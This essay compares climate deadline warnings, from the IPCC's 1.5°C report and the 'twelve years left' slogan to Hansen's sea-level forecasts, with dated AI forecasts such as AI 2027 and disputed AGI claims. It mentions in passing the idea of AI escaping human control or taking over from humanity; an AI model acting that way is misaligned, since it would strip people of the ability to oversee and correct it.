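# Climate deadlines and scientific reticence as a precedent for dated AI warnings

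## What is a dated warning, and why compare AI with climate?

A dated warning is a public warning that ties a danger, or the last chance to prevent it, to a stated year or number of years. Climate campaigners have issued such warnings for decades. The best known is "twelve years left", a slogan that grew out of a 2018 United Nations climate report. People who worry about very capable artificial intelligence now issue dated warnings too, and their critics and some of their allies tell them to look first at how the climate deadlines turned out.

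That advice is divided. Some people conclude from climate history that audiences tire of a dated warning once the date passes. Others conclude that the world heard about warming early, acted slowly, and must act faster on AI. Before choosing between these views, it helps to know what the year in a warning stands for, because people use the same year to make quite different claims.

### Three things a date can mean

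Most climate dates trace back to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC. Two UN bodies set it up in 1988 to give governments regular assessments of climate science, and 195 countries belong to it. According to the IPCC (2021), the panel does no research itself. Hundreds of volunteer scientists assess the published literature, using a defined vocabulary for how sure they are of each finding, and thousands of other experts review the drafts. The reports set out what follows from different emission scenarios but don't tell governments which one to choose.

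The *Headline Statements* from the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming above pre-industrial levels include three sorts of date. One is an action deadline, a date by which someone must act to reach a goal. In modelled pathways that hold warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, net carbon dioxide emissions fall about 45% below 2010 levels by 2030 and reach zero around 2050. This schedule depends on the chosen target, not on any particular change in the atmosphere in 2030. Staying below 2°C allows a slower schedule, in which emissions fall about 25% by 2030 and reach net zero around 2070.

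AI has action deadlines as well. In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly's 80th session, more than 300 prominent figures urged governments to agree on enforceable international bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI by the end of 2026, "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". One signatory, Jean Jouzel, is a former vice president of the IPCC. IPCC authors used models to work back from a temperature limit to 2030, whereas the signatories of the AI call offered no such calculation for 2026.

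An arrival forecast is an estimate of when an event will happen. In 2018, the IPCC judged that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. The World Economic Forum (2023) summarized the panel's next major assessment as narrowing the range to 2030–2035. Even an event measured with thermometers needs a definition. Deceleration's *In-depth* explains that the 2018 range does not refer to the first single year above 1.5°C, since natural swings in the oceans can push one year over that level.

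For AI, the event is usually a capability milestone, a level of ability whose arrival forecasters try to date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather replace all its human researchers with automated ones than keep the best human team in the world but have no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

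Some dated warnings forecast harm. The IPCC projected that sea level in 2100 would be about 0.1 metre lower with 1.5°C of warming than with 2°C. AI warnings are seldom so specific. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote in November 2020 of "something like 50% chance that the point of no return will happen by 2030". This seems to give a date for losing the ability to change the outcome, but the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists it among Kokotajlo's past estimates of when human-level AI would arrive.

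Newspapers also turn forecasts of AI abilities into forecasts of catastrophe, and with less care. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained of coverage that included the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". The forecast was about when certain abilities might appear. To predict the end of humanity, one must also assume that the AI would be dangerous and that nobody would stop it in time. If humanity survives 2027, a reader who saw only the headline can't tell which part of the argument was wrong.

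### Forecasts with an "if" in them

The IPCC's 2030–2052 range is a conditional forecast, which holds only if warming "continues to increase at the current rate." Quoting the range without that condition presents a projection of the current trend as a prediction of what will happen.

Lifland and colleagues also make their 2027 forecast conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post they call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or pace the development of the most advanced AI. If the companies did so, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher, and the forecast would not be wrong. From a distance, a successful warning would look like a false alarm, because in both cases the predicted AI does not appear.

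A forecast that assumes no slowdown can still be tested, because anyone can check whether a slowdown happened. If AI companies continue at full speed through 2027 and the milestone still doesn't appear, that counts against the forecast.

### The most likely year and the median

A person's or group's estimate of when AI will reach a milestone goes by the name of a timeline. Behind the single year that gets quoted there is normally a spread of probabilities, and two common ways of boiling it down can give answers years apart. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. Here is an invented forecaster's view, at the start of 2027, of some milestone:

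| Year | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031 | 7% | 60% |
| 2032–2040 | 20% in total | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | n/a |

The mode is 2027, the single year in which the milestone is most likely to arrive, but the forecaster gives that year only a 20% chance. The median is 2030.

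Suppose 2027 now passes without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else. The years 2028 to 2031 hold 40 of the remaining 80 points of probability, so the median moves to the end of 2031. The forecaster has pushed the date back by about a year without changing any other belief about AI, though somebody reading the headlines would call this a retreat.

Real AI forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape. The AI Futures Project told a reader that this is partly because growth in computing power and human labour is projected to slow over time, which spreads the uncertainty over many later years. Seven months after publishing *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of superhuman AI, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. According to the group's own record, Kokotajlo's median at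 publication was 2028 and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with new medians, which made the change of mind look bigger than it was.

### What AGI means, and why nobody agrees

Many AI timelines predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people, but companies define it differently. 吴 (2026) describes the rival definitions in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese essay on what would count as AGI's arrival. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind grades systems on five levels by how well and how broadly they perform. Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" and ties the idea to risk.

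In September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar game-like settings without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% when the setup preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, declined to call the model AGI. 吴 adds that Astra scored only 41.4% on a test closer to real office work. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported the dispute among specialists, and Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, attributed some of the dispute to a technical term whose meaning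 has shifted.

A forecast of AGI by a given year may never clearly come true or fail. One participant in the discussion of *Broad Timelines* expects people to argue for years over whether AI has become able to take over from humanity, much as they already argue over AGI. Forecasters try to avoid this problem by using narrower milestones. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This is much more precise than "general intelligence", but it depends on a choice that no company is likely to face, so somebody still has to judge what the company *would* do.

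### Why publish a timeline at all

People publish dates despite these drawbacks for several reasons. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and they wanted to be concrete enough for others to argue with and to start a broad conversation. Timelines also guide private decisions. Someone choosing between a five-year doctorate and a job in AI policy needs some idea of how much time there is. Strategy and careers were the uses that came up in the discussion of *Broad Timelines*.

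Another reason to publish a timeline is to persuade, and that purpose makes it a dated warning. *AI 2027* stated that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation". By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, some of the same people, were going from a forecast to a plea for a pause within a few paragraphs.

Some people who want a pause doubt that dates help. *Enough about AI timelines* grants that a good estimate can inform one's own work and serve as outreach, but objects that most updates change no decision. It argues that a plan was already too fragile if a small shift in the forecast can upset it. It also claims that AI is basically at AGI already, and questions what the timelines are leading up to.

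### Two lessons from one history

The case against dated warnings rests on the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after earlier ones seemed false. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus fears this will happen "when true AGI does arrive". A reader commenting on *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, argued that if every generation is told the world will burn within 15 years, they will see in their thirties that not much has changed and find out that people were saying the same before they were born.

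*Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, describes a different way to lose an audience. People came to see the 1.5°C target as a cliff edge, though the science pointed to many thresholds at different temperatures. Then 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C. Although this happened sooner than expected, it still embarrassed campaigners, who had to explain that all was not lost. The writer sees a similar cliff edge forming in arguments over when AGI will arrive, and would put more effort into preparations that hold up under any scenario.

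Those who draw the opposite lesson worry about delay. Before Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis said that the world had taken too long to coordinate on climate and could not "afford the same delay with AI", according to DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023). The same month, *Managing AI Risks* (2023) said that climate change had taken decades to confront and that "for AI, decades could be too long." In Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an energy and climate policy researcher calls AI "climate change on steroids" and draws on the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even an unlikely catastrophe can justify strong policy if it is bad enough. Because some experts place AI's worst risks within several years, the researcher wants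 work on reducing them to begin at once.

These complaints are mostly about governments, but a sharper version blames the scientists. The climate scientist James Hansen used the term "scientific reticence" for researchers' reluctance to speak plainly about a danger they think is serious. The charge that governments act slowly and the charge that scientists are timid need separate evidence, because governments can ignore even a blunt warning.

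### Was climate a success or a failure?

Writers who carry climate lessons over to AI also disagree about how the climate story has gone, and their advice follows from that.

Steve Newman, who wrote the Second Thoughts essay soon after the 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development, thinks the world is starting to make progress on climate change. Solar power has become cheaper than coal, and Newman cites an estimate that existing national commitments would hold warming to 1.7–1.8°C, though the policies actually in place would not. Newman credits this progress to patient work and recommends the same approach for AI, which means building organisations and relationships, collecting early wins, and offering hope instead of doom. Newman calls temperature targets "rallying cries, not fundamental properties of the Earth's climate system" and thinks any numerical limit on AI would be just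 as arbitrary. The one exception Newman allows is the point at which AI could escape human control, but nobody knows where that point is.

This advice assumes a long timeline. Newman wrote that "we still have time to prepare" and that the really serious risks come in the middle and long run. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, there won't be time to carry out most of a long-term strategy. Newman did expect AI to move faster than climate change, possibly much faster, and concluded that safety work would have to speed up or regulation would have to slow AI down.

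Isabel Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, is less optimistic about climate. She notes that the world is not on track for its climate goals and hopes that AI safety will go better. The essay mainly lists similarities between the two debates. Both centre on a point of no return, which climate scientists call a tipping point and AI researchers place at the moment when AI starts to improve itself. Both have their "doomers". Dahlgren suspects that both lack political will more than technical fixes. The essay also mentions that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in September 2025, up from 37% in 2021. This is some evidence against the idea that alarm has already numbed the public, although general concern about AI is a poor guide to how people respond to dates.

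Schwab, who works on climate governance, argues in *What AI governance can learn from climate* that the AI field is ignoring three decades of experience with climate change, a risk whose feedback arrives only after the damage has begun. A reader who works on climate found the parallels convincing and asked how to act on them. Schwab proposed making countries worse off if they leave an AI treaty, campaigning through existing political channels, and basing permission to release a system on its measured capabilities. The third proposal would replace dates with capability thresholds. Schwab's model is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which Schwab says worked because scientists gave policymakers specific things to measure. Schwab concedes that such thresholds have been hard to set for AI because the systems change so fast.

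## How did a climate report become "twelve years left"?

The phrase "twelve years left" does not appear in the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. The slogan came at the end of a long effort to put a number on a vague phrase in a 1992 treaty. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces that effort from the treaty to the countdown clocks on research institutes' websites, and argues that it ended badly.

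### From "dangerous" to a ticking clock

In the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, governments set a goal of preventing "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", where "anthropogenic" means caused by people. The treaty gave no figure for "dangerous", so scientists and negotiators looked for one. They considered the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air, the heat stored in the oceans and sea level before settling on average global temperature. According to Asayama (2021), in *Threshold, budget and deadline*, they chose temperature because it connects emissions with damage and is easy to explain to the public.

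From the mid-1990s, the usual limit on global warming was 2°C. The 2015 Paris Agreement added 1.5°C as a harder target, and its signatories invited the IPCC to study it. The climate researcher Johan Rockström told The Guardian (2018) that people had at first seen the lower figure as a political concession to small island states. After the IPCC's report, campaigners increasingly treated 1.5°C as the line between safe and unsafe.

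The IPCC has not named a temperature at which danger begins. Since 2001 it has published a chart, nicknamed the "burning embers", whose bars darken from white through yellow to red as the temperature rises. Asayama recounts that the designers deliberately blurred the colours, but some readers still saw sharp boundaries.

A government can't cut a temperature directly, though. Around 2009, climate modellers found that peak warming rises almost in a straight line with the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. Any temperature limit therefore implies a fixed total of emissions, called the carbon budget. Emitting less this year leaves more for later years. Once the budget is used up, net emissions have to be zero, or somebody has to take carbon dioxide back out of the air.

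Dividing the remaining carbon budget by the annual rate of emissions gives a date when it will run out. Concordia University in Canada and the Mercator Research Institute in Germany both put that date online as a countdown clock. These clocks resemble the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* created in 1947 to dramatise the threat of nuclear war. But they count real seconds, while the Doomsday Clock's minutes to midnight are a metaphor that experts reset each year by judgment. Asayama and colleagues understand the appeal of a countdown, since degrees and tonnes convey little urgency to non-experts and everybody knows what running out of time feels like.

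Unlike a countdown to a fixed date, these clocks slow down when emissions fall and stop at net zero. They would run backwards if people removed more carbon dioxide than they emitted.

### Two ways to count the years

The figures needed to check the slogan are in the 2018 report's summary for policymakers. There, Allen, Babiker and colleagues, in *Special Report*, estimated that people were emitting 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. For the budget left at the end of 2017 they gave four figures, because the answer depends on how good a chance of staying below 1.5°C one wants and on how one measures the world's temperature. One measure uses air temperatures everywhere. The other combines air temperatures over land with water temperatures at sea, and gives a larger remaining budget. Dividing each budget by 42 gives these dates:

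| Temperature measure | Chance of staying below 1.5°C | Budget left (billion tonnes) | Years at 2018 emissions | Budget runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air everywhere | 66% | 420 | 10.0 | End of 2027 |
| Air everywhere | 50% | 580 | 13.8 | 2031 |
| Air and sea | 66% | 570 | 13.6 | 2031 |
| Air and sea | 50% | 770 | 18.3 | 2036 |

None of these is twelve. It would take a budget of 504 billion tonnes to give exactly twelve years.

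The uncertainties are much larger than the gaps between the rows. Uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions adds or subtracts 400 billion tonnes, or nine and a half years at the 2018 rate, so the estimate behind a website that counts down in seconds could be wrong by a decade. Uncertainty about how much the world has already warmed could shift it by another six years either way, and so could future cuts in other pollutants such as methane. Thawing permafrost and wetlands could use up as much as 100 billion tonnes this century.

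The carbon clock depends partly on judgment, because someone has to choose between a 50% and a 66% chance of staying within the warming limit. That choice alone moves the date by four or five years, so Asayama's contrast between the carbon clock's "precise measurement" and the expert judgment behind the Doomsday Clock is weaker than it looks.

The division also assumes that emissions stay at 42 billion tonnes a year until the budget is gone and then drop immediately to zero. If they had instead fallen in a straight line to zero from the start of 2018, the same 420 billion tonnes would have lasted twenty years.

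The second method divides the remaining warming by the rate of warming instead of using budgets. The IPCC put warming so far at about 1.0°C, rising by 0.2°C a decade. At that rate the remaining 0.5°C takes 25 years, until about 2043. Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and the report's lead author on this question, wrote in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric* (2019) that warming had just passed 1°C and was rising by more than 0.2°C a decade, which would bring it to 1.5°C around 2040.

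Allen also showed how to get twelve years. If warming had reached 1.2°C, the top of the IPCC's likely range, and was rising by 0.25°C a decade, the remaining 0.3°C before 1.5°C would take twelve years, from 2018 to 2030. If warming had reached only 0.8°C, the bottom of the range, and was rising by 0.2°C a decade, the remaining 0.7°C would take 35 years, until 2053, almost exactly the late end of the IPCC's forecast. Getting twelve years requires a high value for both the warming so far and its speed.

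These calculations don't fully fit the account by Asayama and colleagues, in which the temperature limit became a carbon budget and the budget became time remaining. They trace the twelve-year figure to a method by Leach and colleagues, who worked from observed temperatures and deliberately avoided modelled budgets. The clocks and the slogan therefore came from separate calculations that gave roughly similar dates.

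### How 2052 disappeared

At the launch on 8 October 2018, Panmao Zhai, one of the IPCC's co-chairs, gave journalists the whole 2030–2052 range and its condition. Headline writers picked different years from the same report. The Guardian's headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN" (Watts, 2018). The Washington Post used "just over a decade", according to The National Interest, and Carbon Brief found "barely 10 years" in another outlet. The New York Times wrote of a strong risk of crisis "as Early as 2040".

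Bounegru (2020) examined 40 videos that ranked near the top of YouTube searches for the report over four weeks that autumn, and judged that the Guardian's twelve-year phrase was possibly the most widely shared. A single number is easier to repeat than a 22-year range with a condition attached. The slogan dropped the later years, the word "likely" and the assumption that warming would continue at the same rate. Many retellings also described passing 1.5°C as a catastrophe.

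In 2021 the American libertarian magazine Reason made the opposite mistake, arguing in a video that 2052, the late end of the range, was the year to care about. *Video misrepresents UN panel's global warming projections*, a fact check by Jacob and Lloyd Parry for the news agency AFP, quotes Piers Forster, one of the IPCC's authors, as saying that the range meant "around 2040". The IPCC has since moved its central estimate to the early 2030s, which is closer to the Guardian's end of the range than to Reason's, though no headline writer in 2018 could have known that it would.

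### The other 2030

The explanation so far is that twelve years was a forecast of when a certain amount of warming would arrive. Some people who know the report well say the slogan came instead from the 2030 deadline for cutting emissions by 45%. Forster told AFP that 2030 is "the date by which we have to halve CO2 emissions" to have a chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, a September 2019 New York Times article by Wagner and Samaras, gives the same explanation.

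The Guardian's article supports them. Watts began by saying there were "only a dozen years" to keep warming to 1.5°C, gave the 45% cut further down and never mentioned 2052. On launch day the IPCC also tweeted a co-chair's remark that "What happens between now and 2030 is critical", which Transcend's *Global Warming Report, an ‘Ear-Splitting Wake-Up Call’ Warns UN Chief* reproduced. The emission cut is therefore the better explanation of the headline. Bounegru, however, connects the phrase with both findings, and it's easy to see how people confused them, since both include the year 2030, apparently by coincidence. That year is the early end of the forecast's uncertainty range and a round year partway along emission pathways that reach zero around 2050.

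The slogan also misleads as a deadline for action, because "twelve years to act" sounds like twelve years in which to start. In the IPCC's pathways, emissions fall by nearly half by the end of those twelve years. Allen's answer to the young protesters was "we have to act now", with no guarantee of success, since those pathways offered only a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C. One reader of the Guardian's article worried that people would take it as permission to do nothing for twelve years.

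Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, then a new member of the US Congress, publicly gave several versions of the claim. In January 2019 she described young people as saying "The world is gonna end in 12 years if we don't address climate change" (quoted in Inverse's *AOC's "12 Years" Comment Is From This UN Report From October 2018*). ThinkProgress reported that when conservatives attacked her for it, she tweeted that the UN gave the world "12 years left to fix it" and linked to the Guardian. By April her wording was "12 years left to cut our emissions in half", which is close to the IPCC's finding. The science writer Appell (2019), who quoted that version, still thought the rhetoric unhelpful because year twelve will look much like year eleven.

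According to Asayama and colleagues, the movements that drew on the deadline included the Green New Deal, the climate and jobs programme that Ocasio-Cortez championed; the school strikes; the civil disobedience group Extinction Rebellion; and the push that led the UK parliament to declare a climate emergency. Politicians kept the same end year and counted down to it. By February 2021, the former US secretary of state John Kerry was saying that nine years were left.

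### Is there a cliff in 2030?

Climate scientists objected within months, as Axios' *Climate scientists refute 12-year deadline to curb global warming* (2019) reported. Gavin Schmidt, who leads NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told Axios that "Nothing special happens" when the carbon budget runs out; the costs of emissions keep rising. Kate Marvel, also at NASA, called climate change "a slope we slide down" and not a cliff. Four years later, Mukherji, an IPCC author, still had to explain in the Los Angeles Times' *World on ‘thin ice’* (2023) that passing 1.5°C is not "a cliff that we all fall off".

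This objection, which Asayama and colleagues share, has the best evidence. The 2018 summary compares the damage at different levels of warming. Coral reefs decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. Summers without Arctic sea ice occur about once a century at 1.5°C and at least once a decade at 2°C. Those are big differences for half a degree, but the IPCC tied them to temperatures, not to 2030.

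Still, the risks may not rise smoothly with warming. Allen and colleagues also judged that warming of around 1.5–2°C could make part of the Antarctic ice sheet unstable or start the irreversible loss of Greenland's ice. Either could raise the sea by several metres over hundreds to thousands of years. A blogger at Tax Research UK found it "bizarre" that Myles Allen's article didn't mention such tipping points.

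In UCLA's *Daniel Swain in InsideClimate News*, the climate scientist Daniel Swain said that no scientist claims there is a "magical threshold" deciding whether the climate stays habitable, and that treating the twelve-year window as one is "problematic". But he found 2030 useful as a sign of how much the next decade matters. He also thought the slogan might be too lenient, because some key part of the climate system may already have reached a tipping point. If so, there could be several tipping points, and nobody knows when any of them would be reached.

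### What the critics predicted

Asayama and colleagues published their paper in August 2019, ten months after the report. Readers can use the IPCC's figures to check their account of what the slogan gets wrong. Their claims about its political effects were mostly predictions, and they mostly worded them that way, with "could", "may" and "might". They were less careful in their conclusion that setting climate deadlines is "at once both ineffectual and self-defeating".

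Asayama and colleagues predicted that politicians facing a deadline would look for more time instead of cutting emissions. Politicians might let the temperature overshoot the limit and count it as a success if it came down later. Or they might turn to solar geoengineering, which means reflecting sunlight to cool the planet while carbon dioxide keeps building up. Asayama and colleagues call this borrowing time, and it would later require removing carbon dioxide on a huge scale. They draw on scarcity research, which found that people short of money or time tend to borrow without weighing the consequences. They give no example of a government borrowing time because of a climate deadline.

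The point about overshoot has some merit. Some of the IPCC's 1.5°C pathways overshoot the limit by up to 0.1°C, and all of them rely on removing 100 to 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century. But the modellers built in that flexibility before the slogan existed, so the slogan can't have caused it. None of the pathways uses solar geoengineering.

Parliaments, cities and universities were already declaring climate emergencies. Asayama and colleagues also feared that others would "steal" this language to justify geoengineering or authoritarian rule. Authoritarian rule was their worst case, and they gave no example of it.

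They also expected countdowns to reduce climate policy to hitting a number, at the expense of justice. Asayama's later article gives a good counterexample, the Green New Deal. The plan owed some of its urgency to the twelve-year rhetoric, and its backers put health care, housing and guaranteed jobs at its centre, which Asayama admires. Asayama also grants that the slogan may have brought a "focus dividend", the sharper attention that comes with having too little of something.

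The criticism most relevant to other dated warnings is that deadlines "might incite cynical, cry-wolf responses" when the expected disaster doesn't come. Allen had the same fear. He expected that another quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to most of the striking teenagers, who would be taxpayers by 2030, and asked, "And what will they think then?" Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019) summarizes an argument in Scientific American that the deadline frightens people into feeling powerless and that sceptics would use it against the science if 2030 drew near without disaster.

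Sceptics didn't wait twelve years to mock the deadline. Within a week of the report, National Review wrote of those demanding drastic change, "When that fails, they change the deadline and try again" (quoted in The Weekly Sift's *The Media is Failing Us on Climate Change*, 2018). One of the videos in Bounegru's study, from the far-right channel Red Ice TV, had "We Only Have 12 Years (Again!)" in its title. This mockery doesn't show that anyone who had believed the warning stopped believing it. To show that, the critics would have needed evidence of how audiences react after a date has passed, and they cited none.

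Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to disown the deadline openly. They thought its silence looked like endorsement, and that it could not claim neutrality when its findings had helped to create the slogan. The difficulty, as Allen described it, is that as soon as scientists speak out against an environmental slogan, people who want to dismiss the whole issue seize on their words. The conservative outlet TheBlaze used Schmidt's and Marvel's remarks against Ocasio-Cortez, although both scientists were saying that the harm from emissions keeps growing.

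### The case for the date

Wagner and Samaras accept most of the scientific criticism but still defend the date, calling it "entirely wrong, and oh so right". It is wrong because it is far too precise. The IPCC wrote "about" 45% and "around" 2050, and the headlines dropped both qualifiers.

They argue that it is right because machines last a long time. Cars on the road were about twelve years old on average, and one sold in 2020 could still be running in 2040. A few American coal plants from the 1950s were still producing electricity. What people bought and built in the 2020s would therefore determine much of the emissions of the 2030s and 2040s. This part of the defence is solid and doesn't depend on claims about psychology.

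Joeri Rogelj, another of the IPCC report's authors, told AFP that without marked cuts by 2030, emissions would have "pretty much committed the planet to warming beyond 1.5C". Missing that deadline would mean missing the 1.5C goal, but every tonne of emissions avoided afterwards would still help. As Wagner and Samaras write, it will "never be too late" to reduce emissions.

The rest of their defence is that "Concrete, realistic deadlines focus the mind and jump-start action," but they cite no study for this. The timing gives the claim some support, and even Asayama and colleagues write that the headlines "sparked" calls for radical action. But Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, before the IPCC published its report, and in the speech that Asayama quotes she argues from the carbon budget. The slogan spread through a movement that had already started, and neither its defenders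 nor its critics measured how much it added to that movement.

Allen offered the strikers a replacement warning with no deadline, though it is much harder to use as a slogan. Every year without cuts adds another 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that today's teenagers may have to take back out of the air. At £200 a tonne, near the low end of Allen's estimate, removing each year's emissions would cost £8 trillion, roughly what the world spends on energy in a year.

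## Do climate scientists understate the danger?

Critics of "twelve years left" thought campaigners had made the science sound more frightening than it was. James Hansen, who became director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in 1981, made the opposite complaint about his own profession. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) argued that researchers who privately feared a large rise in sea level were holding back from saying so. If he was right, the public should expect worse than the official forecasts. Some of those forecasts are now thirty years old and can be checked against what has happened since.

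### "Name one!"

The idea came to Hansen while a lawyer was questioning him in a lawsuit that car manufacturers had brought against the California Air Resources Board. Hansen had said that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. The manufacturers' lawyer got him to concede that he was not a glaciologist, then asked him to name one who had publicly agreed with him. Hansen couldn't on the spot, but he had sensed deep concern about the ice sheets in conversations and emails with the relevant scientists.

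Hansen suspected what he called the "John Mercer effect". In 1978 Mercer had warned that burning fossil fuels could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Nobody could yet tell who was right, but Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative. Scientists who preached caution also seemed to him to get research money more easily.

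Hansen had a personal grievance about research funding. After he and six colleagues published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of carbon dioxide, the US Department of Energy went back on a promise to fund their research. Hansen (2017), in *Scientific Reticence*, put the loss at $230,000 a year and said the department's other funding decisions had made it clear that scientists should stress uncertainty and ask for more research. One critic of the 1981 paper had made the opposite accusation, that some scientists emphasise the worst case to get the attention of the people who control the funding. Both accusations are plausible but rest on personal observation.

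Hansen thought journals added to the pressure because they more readily accepted papers "larded with caveats". He called caveats essential to science, but worried that there could be too many of them and that the danger might arrive before the evidence was complete.

Hansen's most general argument is that scientists feel the danger of raising a false alarm sooner than the danger of keeping quiet about a real threat. A false alarm can embarrass a scientist within months, while the harm from silence may take decades to appear. Hansen drew on research into "behavioral discounting", people's preference for rewards now over rewards later. This difference in timing could lead even a rational scientist to say too little.

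Hansen's best evidence came from a climate conference in Amherst, Massachusetts, in the late 1980s. He had recently told Congress that human-made warming had begun, and the journal *Science* covered the meeting under the headline "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". But one participant told the reporter that, in a secret ballot, most of the scientists there would say that greenhouse warming had probably begun. Another was bothered by a scientist "telling Congress things that we are reluctant to say ourselves." Two remarks can't establish what most of the scientists thought, but both describe people who believed more than they would say publicly.

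Hansen conceded a point to the plaintiff, admitting that all this was subjective and that he could not see how to prove that scientists were being reticent about the ice.

### Five metres by 2095

Hansen feared a fast rise in sea level because of the way ice sheets break up. Melting snow darkens and absorbs more sunlight, which melts more snow. The water drains through the ice and lubricates its base, so the ice slides faster towards the sea. Warm ocean water also thins the floating ice shelves that hold the glaciers back. When the Larsen B shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula collapsed, the glaciers behind it sped up far inland. Because these processes reinforce one another, Hansen expected ice loss to multiply instead of growing by steady steps.

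He gave an example in which the ice sheets add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and the amount doubles every decade as long as emissions keep growing. By 2095 they would have added 511 cm. About half of that would come in the final decade and only 3 cm in the first twenty years, so people on the coast would see little sign of the problem until late.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the amount doubles every twenty years instead of every ten, the same calculation gives 52 cm by 2095 and doesn't reach five metres until about 2160. If it never doubles, the total by 2095 is 9 cm. Hansen wrote that he could not prove his ten-year figure, but he was confident that it gave "a far better estimate than a linear response". He thought it nearly certain that unchecked emissions would raise the sea by several metres on a timescale of a century.

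Satellites have since measured the first two decades. Otosaka, Shepherd and colleagues (2023), in *Mass balance of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets*, combined 50 estimates that researchers had made from changes in the ice's height, its speed and its gravitational pull. About 361 billion tonnes of lost ice raise the sea by a millimetre, which gives the last column here:

| Period | Greenland's loss (billion tonnes a year) | Antarctica's loss (billion tonnes a year) | Both | Sea-level rise (mm a year) |
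|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1996 | 35 | 70 | 105 | 0.3 |
| 1997–2001 | 48 | 19 | 67 | 0.2 |
| 2002–2006 | 180 | 62 | 242 | 0.7 |
| 2007–2011 | 280 | 130 | 410 | 1.1 |
| 2012–2016 | 213 | 150 | 363 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 | 257 | 115 | 372 | 1.0 |

Hansen's starting figure was very accurate, since at these rates the ice sheets added 1.0 cm to sea level from 2005 to 2014. A doubling every ten years did not look extreme in 2007 either, because ice losses were in the middle of a sixfold increase.

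The increase then stopped, and from 2015 to 2020 the ice sheets were still adding about 1 cm a decade to sea level. Velicogna, Sutterley and colleagues (2025) tracked both sheets with gravity satellites from 2002 to 2025 and found average losses of 251 billion tonnes a year in Greenland and 101 billion in Antarctica, with "negligible acceleration" in either. That puts the contribution for 2015–2025 at roughly 1 cm, half of Hansen's 2 cm. Greenland's losses have been below average in the latest years. The US agency NOAA reported a loss of 55 billion tonnes in the year to August 2024, against an average of 266 billion, and CPOM's *European State of the Climate (ESOTC) 2025 report points to loss* (2026) gives 139 billion for 2025.

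Hansen's example was a conditional forecast, but its condition was met. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) reports that greenhouse gas emissions over 2015–2024 were the highest on record, so lower emissions can't explain why the forecast was wrong.

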